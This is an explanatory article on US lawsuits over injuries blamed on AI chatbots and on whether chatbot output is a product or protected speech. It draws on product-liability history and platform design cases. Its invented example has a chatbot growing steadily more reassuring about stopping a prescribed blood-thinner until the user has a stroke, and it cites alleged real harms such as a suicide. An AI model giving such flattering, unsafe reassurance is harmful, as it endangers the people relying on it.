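# Test-case litigation over harms caused by AI systems, and whether a model's output is a product or speech

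## What a test case is and what an AI injury claim must prove

A test case is a lawsuit that lawyers choose and run to settle a legal question for people who sue later, as well as to win compensation for the claimant. In the United States, injured people and their families are suing the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which people can use for many tasks their makers never specified. Some of these suits could become test cases on whether a model's output (the text, image or action it produces in response to a user) is legally a product, like a kettle, or speech, like a newspaper column. A claimant may be able to win without proving carelessness if the output is a product, but the US Constitution may bar the claim altogether if it is speech.

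No American appeals court appears to have answered that question by early December 2026, and new claims keep arriving. In one week of October, eight state attorneys general filed complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and private plaintiffs filed five more, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

In a narrower sense, given in FindLaw's legal dictionary, a test case is one representative case chosen from many to avoid a flood of litigation, and all the parties to the other cases must agree to accept its outcome. A test case in the broader sense needs no such agreement, because its rule reaches later cases through precedent, the practice by which judges follow earlier decisions. Both kinds require a real dispute. USLegal's *Test Case Law and Legal Definition* explains that the Constitution allows courts to hear only actual cases or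 controversies, so two friendly parties cannot stage a lawsuit to get an answer they both want. A campaign group that hopes for a ruling on chatbots therefore needs someone whom a chatbot has at least arguably harmed.

An ordinary injury claim may look identical to a test case on paper. The difference tends to show when the company offers money. A claimant who wants only compensation has every reason to take a good offer, and doing so ends any chance of a ruling.

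In a mass tort, hundreds or thousands of people say that the same product injured them, and they sue separately. One judge may handle the early stages of all the suits together, as in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Courts often try a few representative claims first, in bellwether trials. The verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth and settle them, but a verdict for one claimant does not ordinarily create a rule that the others can rely on. A mass tort can still produce a test case if one of its suits goes to an appeals court on a disputed point of law.

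### One claim from filing to appeal

Take an invented claimant, Ruth Keller of Sacramento, who has a prescription for a medicine that prevents blood clots. For seven months she asks a general-purpose chatbot about the side effects. Its replies grow steadily more reassuring about doing without the medicine, she stops taking it, and she has a stroke. The company never marketed the chatbot for medical use. That would not make her case a strange one: the public may use a general-purpose chatbot for health questions even where nobody has specifically promoted it for them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) observes. (The Service is the research arm of the US Congress.)

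Keller can sue in the federal trial court for her part of California because the company is based in another state, but the court would apply mostly California law to her claim. Tort law, the rules on civil wrongs that cause injury, is largely state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

**The complaint.** Keller's lawyers file a complaint and deliver a copy to the company. Filing it doesn't decide anything or bind anyone. The complaint states the injury, how the defendant caused it, why this court has the power to hear the case, and the relief the claimant wants, according to *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's public guide. Her lawyers would probably plead several legal theories together. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, brought nine causes of action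 against OpenAI that November, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' alert *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings, that OpenAI was negligent in both the design and the warnings, and that the company competed unfairly by offering what amounted to psychotherapy without a licence.

**The motion to dismiss.** The defendant typically responds next, with either an answer to the complaint or a motion to dismiss it (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In a motion to dismiss, the company argues that even if everything Keller alleges is true, the law gives her no claim. The judge assumes her facts are true and rules only on the law, so questions of product status and free speech usually first come up here. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State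 University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the same attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

If the judge grants the motion, Keller's case is over unless she may amend the complaint or wins an appeal. If the judge denies it, her case continues. Rinkerman (2026) cautions in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that denying the motion does not decide whether the alleged facts are true or whether the claim will succeed. That caution applies to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a Florida federal judge held in May 2025 that a chatbot app could count as a product. The ruling also does not bind any other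 court. The US Supreme Court said in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent "even upon the same judge" in a different case.

**Disclosure of evidence.** Once the motion has failed, the case moves to discovery, in which the parties must exchange documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Keller would want the company's safety tests and its records of similar complaints, and the company would want her medical file and the rest of her chat history. The judge rules on disputes over what each side must produce, and those rulings apply only to this case.

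Many cases settle at this stage or earlier, partly because of the wait for trial. The Congressional Research Service gave a median of 27 months from filing to trial in 2019, which is a long time for someone with hospital bills. A settlement binds the people who sign it but leaves the legal question unresolved. The judge can also decide the case without a trial if the evidence is beyond dispute.

At trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law to the jurors. The jurors decide whether the company is responsible for Keller's injury and, if so, how much it must pay. Keller must prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that her account is more likely than not to be true. This is a much lower standard than the one in a criminal trial. The judgment binds Keller and the company. A large verdict might frighten other AI companies into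 changing their products, but judges in later cases don't have to follow it.

**The appeal.** The losing side can go to a court of appeals, whose judges review whether the trial judge applied the law correctly (*Welcome to the Federal Courts*). They do not hear the witnesses again. Federal appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit, which normally sits in panels of three judges. This is the first stage at which a decision can bind people outside the case. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a Georgetown handout for law students, distinguishes binding precedent, which a court must follow, from persuasive precedent, which a court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing. A published Ninth Circuit ruling binds every federal trial court in the circuit's territory but is only persuasive for courts in Ohio or Florida. Later Ninth Circuit panels will also follow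 it unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

State courts, however, form separate systems, and as Wayne and colleagues point out, federal appeals courts do not bind them, even within the same territory. California law determines whether a chatbot's output is a product, so the California Supreme Court is the final authority on that question. The US Supreme Court is the final authority on whether the output is protected speech, because that is a question of federal law. If Keller won on both questions in the Ninth Circuit, a state judge in Sacramento could still rule that the output is not a product. Had she sued in state court, a published ruling on the product question from a California appeals court would have bound state trial judges.

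The closest federal appeal is about a statute, not an injury, and would not decide whether Keller had bought a product. The Eighth Circuit is reviewing a Minnesota law that allows fines of up to $500,000 each time a company lets a user reach a tool for making fake nude images. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the case may clarify some of the First Amendment's limits on AI regulation.

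### Negligence and strict liability

Keller has two main routes to compensation. The first is negligence, and it has four elements:

- **Duty.** The company owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her.
- **Breach.** It failed to take that care, for instance by releasing the model without testing how it handled questions about prescriptions.
- **Causation.** The breach caused her injury.
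- **Damage.** She suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises. A stroke plainly qualifies. Had bad investment advice cost her nothing but money, courts would have been less willing to hear a negligence claim.

The Congressional Research Service divides causation into two parts. The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough to make liability fair, which usually means that the company could reasonably have anticipated this sort of harm. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), says more simply that the negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

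The second route is strict product liability, under which a seller pays for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. Instead of duty and breach, Keller would have to prove that the company supplied a product in the course of business and that the product was defective when it left the company's control. She would also have to prove that she suffered an injury and that the defect caused it. She can sue anyone in the chain of supply, including a distributor that knew nothing of the defect, according to Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

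She would allege a design defect, a danger in how every copy of the product is made. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. A claimant can also win under a second test, which compares the design's risks with its benefits.

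This claim may be only slightly easier to prove than negligence, despite what the definitions suggest. The notes to the same instruction cite a 1998 California ruling that there is "no practical difference" between the two claims in design cases. They also record one difference that could decide a close case. Under the risk-benefit test, once Keller has shown that the design caused her injury in a foreseeable use, the company must prove that the product was not defective, whereas in negligence she must prove that the company was careless.

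On either route, the company can argue that Keller was partly to blame because she stopped a prescribed medicine without asking her doctor. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), jurors decide the claimant's percentage of responsibility. If they set her damages at $1 million and her share at 30 per cent, she collects $700,000. Misuse defeats a strict liability claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury.

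### Product, service or speech

Keller can claim strict liability only if the chatbot is a product. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, but the case cited for this is a 1984 California tax dispute over programs on punched cards, which is weak support for a rule about injuries. If the chatbot is a service, she can sue only for negligence. If its output is speech, the defendant can raise two further defences.

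The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish or suppress speech, including a court's power to order damages for it. According to slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, argued in a January 2025 motion to dismiss that the amendment prohibits tort liability against media and technology companies for allegedly harmful speech. The protection has limits, and some defamation suits can still proceed.

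Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so Facebook is not liable for a user's libel. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reports that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, thinks it does not protect a company whose AI creates the content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also sets out the opposite argument, that a chatbot only recombines its users' prompts and other people's writing from its training data.

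| If the output is | Fault the claimant must prove | Main defences | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | None; proof of a defect takes its place | No defect; unforeseeable misuse; the claimant's share of the blame | Users, and others whose injury was reasonably foreseeable |
| A service | Carelessness | No duty; reasonable care; the claimant's share of the blame | Anyone to whom the provider owed a duty of care |
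| Speech | Depends on the wrong alleged; in defamation, usually fault about the falsehood | First Amendment; Section 230, if someone else provided the content | The person wronged, such as the one whose reputation suffered |

The last column matters most to bystanders. Suppose Keller had her stroke at the wheel and hit a cyclist. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) notes that product liability covers injuries to third parties as well as buyers. The cyclist could therefore sue the company by showing that the defect caused a foreseeable injury. In a negligence suit, the cyclist would first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot company owes a duty of care to strangers on the road.

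Claimants who call the output a product, the first row of the table, hope to avoid both the First Amendment and Section 230, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains. But more than one row can apply to the same case. A doctor who gives careless advice is speaking and providing a service at the same time, and an app may be a product while the words on its screen are speech. Keller's lawyers could sue over the app's lack of a warning about prescriptions and of any way to pass a user to a pharmacist, and separately over the sentences that told her she would be fine. A judge might let the first claim go to a jury and dismiss the second.

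The Ninth Circuit divided a single website in this way in a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com. It held that Section 230 protected the site's open text box, where users wrote whatever they liked, but not the search and email systems that the company had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether children were present.

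## What earlier test cases over consumer products needed to succeed

The strict liability claim that Ruth Keller would bring has existed in California only since 1963. Judges created it and much of modern negligence law on products in lawsuits over a car, a bottle of ginger beer and a power tool. Only the ginger beer case looks like a deliberate test case. The other two reached a high court because the manufacturer lost and appealed.

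### A car, a snail and a lathe

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Lawyers call the link between buyer and seller privity of contract, and often trace the rule to an 1842 English ruling about a mail coach that broke down. The rule protected manufacturers, who mostly sold through dealers. New York's courts made an exception for things dangerous by nature, such as mislabeled poison.

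Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out of it when a wheel made of defective wood crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it, and argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916) pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. He held, for a majority of New York's highest court, that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than the buyer if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that those people will use it without testing it again.

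Cardozo presented this as a small extension of existing law. New York judges had already applied the poison exception to a painters' scaffold, a coffee urn and bottles of aerated water. The chief judge dissented. He said that the ruling went further than any the court had approved, and that the wheel's maker had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels before this one without a known defect.

Van Detta (2026) argues in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that New York's intermediate appeals courts slowed the new rule's progress when they had to apply it to other products.

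In March 1929, Scotland's Court of Session decided *Mullen v AG Barr*, in which two sets of claimants said they had found dead mice in bottles of ginger beer. A majority of the judges still followed the old rule that a manufacturer owed consumers no duty of care without a contract, unless it had concealed a known danger or sold something dangerous in itself, such as explosives. The judges also held that a mouse in a bottle did not prove carelessness.

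Twenty days later Walter Leechman, a Glasgow solicitor who had worked for the losing side, started a nearly identical case. His new client, May Donoghue, said that a friend had bought her ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley in August 1928, and that a decomposing snail had floated out of the bottle. Donoghue had no contract with anybody, because the contract with the café was her friend's. The bottle was opaque, so the café owner could not have seen the snail. She claimed £500 from the bottler, David Stevenson.

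The first judge let Donoghue's claim proceed. Stevenson appealed to the same four judges who had decided *Mullen*, and they ruled for him by three to one. According to Taylor (1991), in *Mrs. Donoghue's Journey*, they saw no legal difference between a mouse and a snail. Donoghue's junior barrister later recalled that her side had been "on a very sticky wicket", in a memoir published by the Scottish Council of Law Reporting.

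The only court left was the House of Lords in London, then the final court for Scottish civil cases. An appellant there normally had to put up security for the other side's costs, which Donoghue could not afford. She petitioned for pauper status, which removed that requirement, and swore that she was not worth five pounds in all the world. Her minister and two church elders certified her poverty. The House granted the petition in March 1931, and her barristers worked without pay.

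They argued only that a manufacturer who sells food or drink in a form that nobody can inspect before consuming it must take reasonable care that it is fit to consume. In May 1932 the Lords agreed by three to two. Lord Atkin applied the duty to products generally, if the maker intends them to reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. He also wrote the broader "neighbour principle", that people must take care not to injure those they can reasonably foresee their actions will closely affect. Lord Macmillan, also in the majority, drew on *MacPherson* as persuasive precedent in his speech, which the Scottish Council of Law Reporting reproduces.

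No court decided whether there was a snail in Donoghue's bottle. The Lords assumed that her account was true, much as an American judge does on a motion to dismiss. She later settled, though reports differ on whether she received £100 or £200, according to Henderson Chambers' *The snail that never was* (2022). The evidence that Leechman planned a test case is circumstantial, but the writ was issued within three weeks of *Mullen*, which is hard to explain otherwise.

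Even after these rulings, a claimant generally had to prove carelessness. The main alternative was to sue for breach of warranty, a promise about the product that the seller had made or that the law implied. But warranty claims were subject to the technical rules of sales law. In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. Two years later, he was turning a piece of wood when the wood flew out of the machine and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the set screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

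The manufacturer appealed, partly because Greenman had waited ten and a half months before giving notice of the breach of warranty. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) rejected that objection and could have stopped there. Instead he held, for a unanimous California Supreme Court, that even without a warranty, a manufacturer is strictly liable when it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injures someone. Like Cardozo, Traynor could point to many earlier rulings, on grinding wheels, vaccines, hair dye and other goods, in which judges had reached similar results while still calling the basis a warranty.

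### Forty years of losses against the tobacco companies

Smokers had better facts than Donoghue and, as strict liability spread, better law, but they still lost. The first sued in 1954. According to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*, the companies argued in the early suits that tobacco was harmless, that something else had caused the cancer, or that the smoker had accepted the risk. They won all of those suits. They also deliberately made each case so expensive that few people sued, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a US Surgeon General's report.

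The evidence that would have helped smokers was in the tobacco companies' files. In a 1963 memo quoted in PBS's timeline, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Rose Cipollone sued in 1983 and died the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court reversed the decision. In the same case, the US Supreme Court held in 1992 that the federal law on cigarette warnings overrode some of smokers' claims under state law.

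In the 1990s, internal papers that a paralegal had smuggled out of Brown & Williamson reached Congressman Henry Waxman. They contradicted what tobacco executives had told Congress, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. A lawsuit that Minnesota began in 1994 then made millions more pages public. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* notes that later claimants used them as evidence.

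The states also made a different claim, for what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and a state could not be said to have accepted the risk of smoking. Legislators helped them. EBSCO's *Tobacco industry settlement* describes a Florida statute that made it easy for the state to sue, and a Mississippi rule that stopped the companies from arguing that cigarette taxes offset the cost of care. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers. The basic payments came to more than $204 billion through 2025, according to *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the state of Massachusetts.

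Individual smokers did less well. In 1996 a jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, who had lung cancer. HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* identifies this as the first verdict that a tobacco company paid, and the company did not pay until 2001. Some of the largest awards were cut to a small fraction on appeal. One California jury awarded $28 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, but the final figure was $13.8 million.

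In 1999 the jury in *Engle*, a Florida class action, found that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and that the manufacturers had conspired to hide the dangers. The Florida Supreme Court threw out a $145 billion punitive award in 2006 and ended the class action, but it let former class members rely on the jury's findings in their own suits. They filed about 8,000 suits, in which they no longer had to prove that cigarettes cause cancer. By the end of 2013, smokers had won about two-thirds of the verdicts, 71 to the companies' 34, according to HHS.

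### Who chooses which cases produce a rule

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, offers an explanation for records like the tobacco companies'. He divides litigants into one-shotters, such as an accident victim, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, such as an insurer, who expect many similar cases. Repeat players have experienced lawyers and can absorb a loss. They can also "play for rules", which means settling cases that seem likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fighting or appealing those in which they expect a favorable one. The accident victim needs the money and is unlikely to be in court again, so the rule is worth little to her.

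In one of Galanter's examples, a car manufacturer sued by one of its dealers could sensibly spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. Another example is the US government, which took about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The visible benefit of this selectivity was modest, as the government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, compared with roughly two-thirds for appellants in general.

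According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, later research found that organisations do tend to beat individuals in court. But organisations have more money, so that finding cannot show how much of their success comes from choosing cases well.

Stevenson, the ginger beer bottler, did not settle to avoid a bad precedent. According to ICLR, his leading counsel expected to lose in the House of Lords but thought he had a very strong case on the facts. Had Stevenson offered Donoghue her £500 in 1931, *Mullen* might have remained the law of Scotland for years. Leechman, Donoghue's solicitor, was closer to a repeat player than his opponent, since he had already lost this argument once and knew which judges he had to get past. In the tobacco cases, the lawyers who brought *Engle* had also represented some 60,000 flight attendants harmed by secondhand smoke. A claimant who will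 sue only once can get this kind of experience from a lawyer, a campaign group or an attorney general. The lawyer must still accept a good settlement if the client wants it.

The economic model in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (2025) leads to a different conclusion about who wants a ruling. In the model, clearer law usually benefits defendants, so claimants have a reason to settle or drop their cases, and defendants may provoke test cases to clarify the law. Buick and the maker of the Shopsmith did force the rulings against them by appealing, but they had misjudged how the courts would rule.

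### A mathematical model of choosing cases

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) models a litigator, such as a campaign group, that chooses which cases the highest court hears, much as one might choose training data. Each case is a point whose position represents its facts. The high court decides cases by a fixed rule, *f\**. A lower court knows only the high court's past decisions and works out its own rule, *f*, from them. The litigator wants lower courts to follow a third rule, *g*, so it brings cases that make *f* and *g* disagree as rarely as possible over the future cases it cares about.

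In the simplest model, each case has a score from 0 to 100 for how far a company's design choices contributed to a chatbot injury, and lower courts follow the precedent with the closest score. The high court would find for any claimant who scores 60 or more. The only precedent is a claimant's loss at 10, so lower courts reject every claim. A group that wants claimants to win from 40 upwards brings a case at 70 and wins. Lower courts now find for every claimant above 40, because those scores are closer to 70 than to 10. Claimants between 40 and 60 win even though the high court would have ruled against them.

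The strongest available case would have achieved less because it was further from the disputed cases. On a scale of case strength, a win at 90 puts the boundary at 50.

The main theorem covers cases whose facts vary along many dimensions. The lower court separates wins from losses with a straight boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest case on each side. If the litigator can achieve its preferred boundary, two well-chosen cases are enough, a win and a loss equally close to the boundary on opposite sides. Whether it can depends on the high court's views and on existing precedent. The litigator's boundary must be tilted less than 90 degrees from the high court's, with both favouring claimants in broadly the same direction. If the two boundaries cross, no precedent may lie in the region where they give different outcomes or exactly on the litigator's boundary. If they are parallel,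 no precedent may be nearer to the litigator's boundary than the high court's boundary is.

Dutz and colleagues also show that picking the most helpful case each time can backfire, because a precedent that helps now may block a better boundary later. A litigator can even gain from a case it is certain to lose, but only if it wants some claimants to win and others to lose. In the one-dimensional version, a group that wanted every claimant to win could never benefit from a loss, since a loss can only turn nearby cases against claimants.

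The model assumes that the litigator knows how the high court will rule. If the court's real threshold in the example were 75, the case at 70 would lose and lower courts would keep rejecting everybody. Lawyers sometimes deal with this uncertainty by starting small. Digital Freedom Fund's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit Guideline 6* (2022) describes using test cases with a few clients to try out the arguments and see how the opponent responds before a larger class action.

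The model also assumes that nobody else brings cases. An AI company that lost in a lower court at 55 could appeal and win, which would move the boundary from 40 to 62.5. The company would be acting as what Galanter calls a repeat player, and its win would leave claimants worse off than if lower courts had known the high court's threshold of 60.

The model's high court gives no reasons, which is a larger departure from real law. The Scottish judges followed the nearest precedent, as the model's lower court does. The nearest precedent to Donoghue's snail was a case about a mouse, so she lost. She won in the House of Lords because the Lords adopted a principle that covered both animals. Dutz and colleagues call their model highly stylised and suggest adding reasons, uncertainty and rival litigators. For now, it is more useful for finding mistakes in choosing cases than for predicting what a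 court will do.

### A checklist, and Rosenberg's objection

Keller's lawyers could ask six questions of her case before treating it as a test case:

1. Does the old rule give an indefensible result on these facts? Buick's argument would have protected only the dealer. Keller would want a comparison as awkward for the chatbot company.
2. Have judges already come close to the new rule? Cardozo had the scaffold and the coffee urn. Keller might use the recent trials over the design of social media apps.
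3. Can she ask for something narrow? Donoghue's barristers confined their argument to food and drink that nobody could inspect. Keller's could confine theirs to a missing warning about prescription medicines.
4. Can the company blame her? This defence worked against smokers for decades, and Keller stopped taking her medicine without asking a doctor. It is the weakest part of her case.
5. Can she refuse a settlement, and can her lawyers afford to lose twice before they win? Donoghue's could, because they worked for nothing.
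6. Can she get the company's internal records? *Donoghue* turned on a point of law and did not need them. The tobacco cases did.

A case could pass all six and still change very little, if the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg is right. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he argued that American courts can almost never produce significant social reform by themselves, because judges depend on precedent and political support and have few ways to enforce their decisions. His best-known evidence is school segregation, which the Supreme Court ruled against in 1954. A decade later, only about one black child in a hundred in the South attended school with white children. The share rose quickly after Congress and the executive branch stepped in.

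The three product cases are difficult for Rosenberg's argument, though they made smaller changes than the reforms he had in mind. *Greenman* needed no new agency or statute. Once a court holds a manufacturer strictly liable, the manufacturer owes money that courts can collect through their own procedures. A ruling that a chatbot's output is a product would work the same way, but it could still spread slowly from state to state, as *MacPherson* did.

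Tobacco fits Rosenberg's argument much better. State legislators made the lawsuits easier, and a congressman helped to expose the documents. Litigation did put pressure on politicians by pushing the companies into a proposed national settlement in 1997, which became a Senate bill the following year. *The Upside of Losing* (Depoorter 2016) argues that even a defeat can create such pressure, by showing the public how badly the current law treats someone. But the bill failed, and the 1998 agreement that replaced it was weaker. It left out two of the bill's measures: fines on companies of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough, and broad power for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over tobacco products. Many states also failed to keep funding their tobacco control programmes from the settlement money, which observers cited by HHS called the settlement's greatest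 disappointment. The FDA did not get its power over tobacco until 2009, when Congress passed a law based on the failed bill.

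## How claims against online platforms moved from content to design

Section 230 used to end most injury suits against websites at the motion to dismiss, because the harm had usually come through something another user posted. Plaintiffs' lawyers responded by suing over features the companies themselves had built. This approach failed against a dating app in 2019 but worked against Snapchat in 2021. In March 2026, a 20-year-old Californian used it to win $6 million from Meta and Google. Suits against AI companies, such as the Shamblin family's, now take the same approach.

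### Grindr, Snapchat and Omegle

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and used them to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace for sex. More than a thousand men answered the profiles. Herrick complained to Grindr repeatedly before suing in 2017. His lawyers argued that the app was a defective product because it had no effective way of detecting and blocking abusive users.

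The federal courts in New York treated this as a complaint about content, because the men came in response to what the ex-boyfriend had written, and Grindr could have protected Herrick only by finding and removing it. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the dismissal. It also rejected Herrick's claim that Grindr should have warned him. He had closed his account about a year before the fake profiles appeared, so a warning would have come too early to help.

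*Lemmon v. Snap* concerned a dangerous feature that Snap itself had built. Snapchat's Speed Filter let users display their speed on a photo or video, and many users suspected that the app would reward them for recording 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a car crash in May 2017, minutes after one of them had used the filter. The parents of the two passengers sued Snap for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

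In 2021, the Ninth Circuit reinstated Lemmon v. Snap, the parents' suit over Snapchat's speed filter. The court reasoned that Snap's alleged breach was of a manufacturer's duty to avoid unreasonably dangerous designs, which is distinct from a publisher's role of reviewing material and deciding whether to run it. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. The court added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing their sons other people's pictures of speeding. Snap withdrew the filter the month after the ruling.

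A.M. was 11 when Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, connected her with a man in his late thirties who then sexually exploited her for years. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, had also represented Herrick. This time Goldberg challenged the pairing of children with adults, which happened before either person had sent anything. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon refused to dismiss the design claims, because Omegle could have kept children and adults apart without reviewing messages.

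The parties settled in November 2023, before the case reached an appeals court. Omegle closed for good that month, which A.M.'s lawyers described as a term of the settlement. Few judgments could have given her as much, but the settlement left later claimants with only a trial judge's ruling. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Oregon, ruled the other way on similar facts. A boy who had joined Grindr at 15 by giving a false age said that the app had matched him with men who raped him. The court held that Section 230 barred his design claims because Grindr could not have met the duty he proposed without interfering in communication between its users.

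A lawyer cannot avoid Section 230 just by writing "design" in the complaint. *Lemmon* is the safest precedent to follow because the Speed Filter would have been dangerous even if no other user had posted anything.

### Two judges and one set of allegations

Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube face more than 3,000 complaints from users or their families who say the platforms are addictive, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles handles the California state cases in a coordinated proceeding, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland handles the federal ones. In autumn 2023 they ruled a month apart on much the same allegations and disagreed about whether product liability applied.

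Kuhl rejected every product claim in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), reasoning from the problems that product liability was meant to solve. Buyers like Greenman had no contract with the manufacturer and could not easily prove what had gone wrong in its factory. A social media company deals directly with each user, and its algorithms tailor the experience to the individual, so it doesn't supply everyone with the same thing. The families also alleged that the company had intended the harmful features, so there was no hidden fault whose cost the law needed to allocate.

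Kuhl also thought the usual tests for a defect did not fit. Jurors know what a lawn mower is for, and can say whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. But a grandmother may use Facebook only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers, so she thought jurors could not identify one ordinary expectation, or one set of benefits to weigh against the risks. She compared applying product liability to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The companies called their own platforms "products", but that did not change her mind.

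SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend the doctrine anyway, because the companies are best placed to build safer designs and bear the cost of injuries. Traynor used similar reasoning about manufacturers in 1963. Kuhl answered that if easier proof and cost-sharing were reason enough, almost any tort could become a product claim.

She let the ordinary negligence claim proceed. Everyone in California must take reasonable care not to injure others, and the families alleged that the companies had failed to do so in designing and running their platforms. Following *Lemmon*, she held that Section 230 did not bar claims over features that were harmful regardless of what the user was watching. One boy's parents said that he had used Facebook and Instagram secretly and lost sleep. His claim was about the features that kept him on the platforms and excluded his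 parents, rather than the content he viewed.

Under California procedure, a demurrer fails if any of the facts alleged would support the claim. One valid theory was enough for the whole negligence claim to proceed, so Kuhl did not have to rule on every feature.

Gonzalez Rogers considered each function separately, asking first whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protected it, and then whether what remained resembled a tangible product. She found that parental controls did, for example, because they are comparable to child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. She also allowed claims that the companies should have given users optional tools to limit their own time, but not claims that they should have set limits by default, because a default limit would restrict what the platform published.

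| Feature | Kuhl, state court (negligence) | Gonzalez Rogers, federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Feed with no end | Allowed | Barred by Section 230 |
| Notifications that draw users back | Allowed | Barred by Section 230 for users' posts, and by the First Amendment for the company's own messages |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Allowed | Allowed |
| Poor parental controls, or tools for hiding use from parents | Allowed | Allowed |
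| No optional tools for limiting one's own time | No separate ruling | Allowed |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | No separate ruling | Allowed |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Not part of these claimants' injuries | Barred by Section 230 |

"Allowed" means only that the claim survived the first challenge. Families had a more favorable legal classification in federal court, where some functions could count as products, but more of their allegations survived in state court. The endless feed was the feature most central to their theory of addiction, and they could take claims about it to a jury only in Kuhl's state court.

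### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., a young woman from Chico, brought the first personal injury case to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She had also sued Snap and TikTok. Both settled in January 2026, TikTok hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

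Meta had tried to end the case before trial by arguing that the content caused K.G.M.'s harm. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl wrote that Meta could make that argument to the jury, but that K.G.M. had evidence that features encouraging compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in her harm. The jury would have to decide which explanation was right.

The jury instructions tried to separate content from design. According to a critical commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, Judge Kuhl told jurors that they could hold a company liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of its platform's design or operation, and not for allowing or recommending other people's content. The features included endless scrolling on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube.

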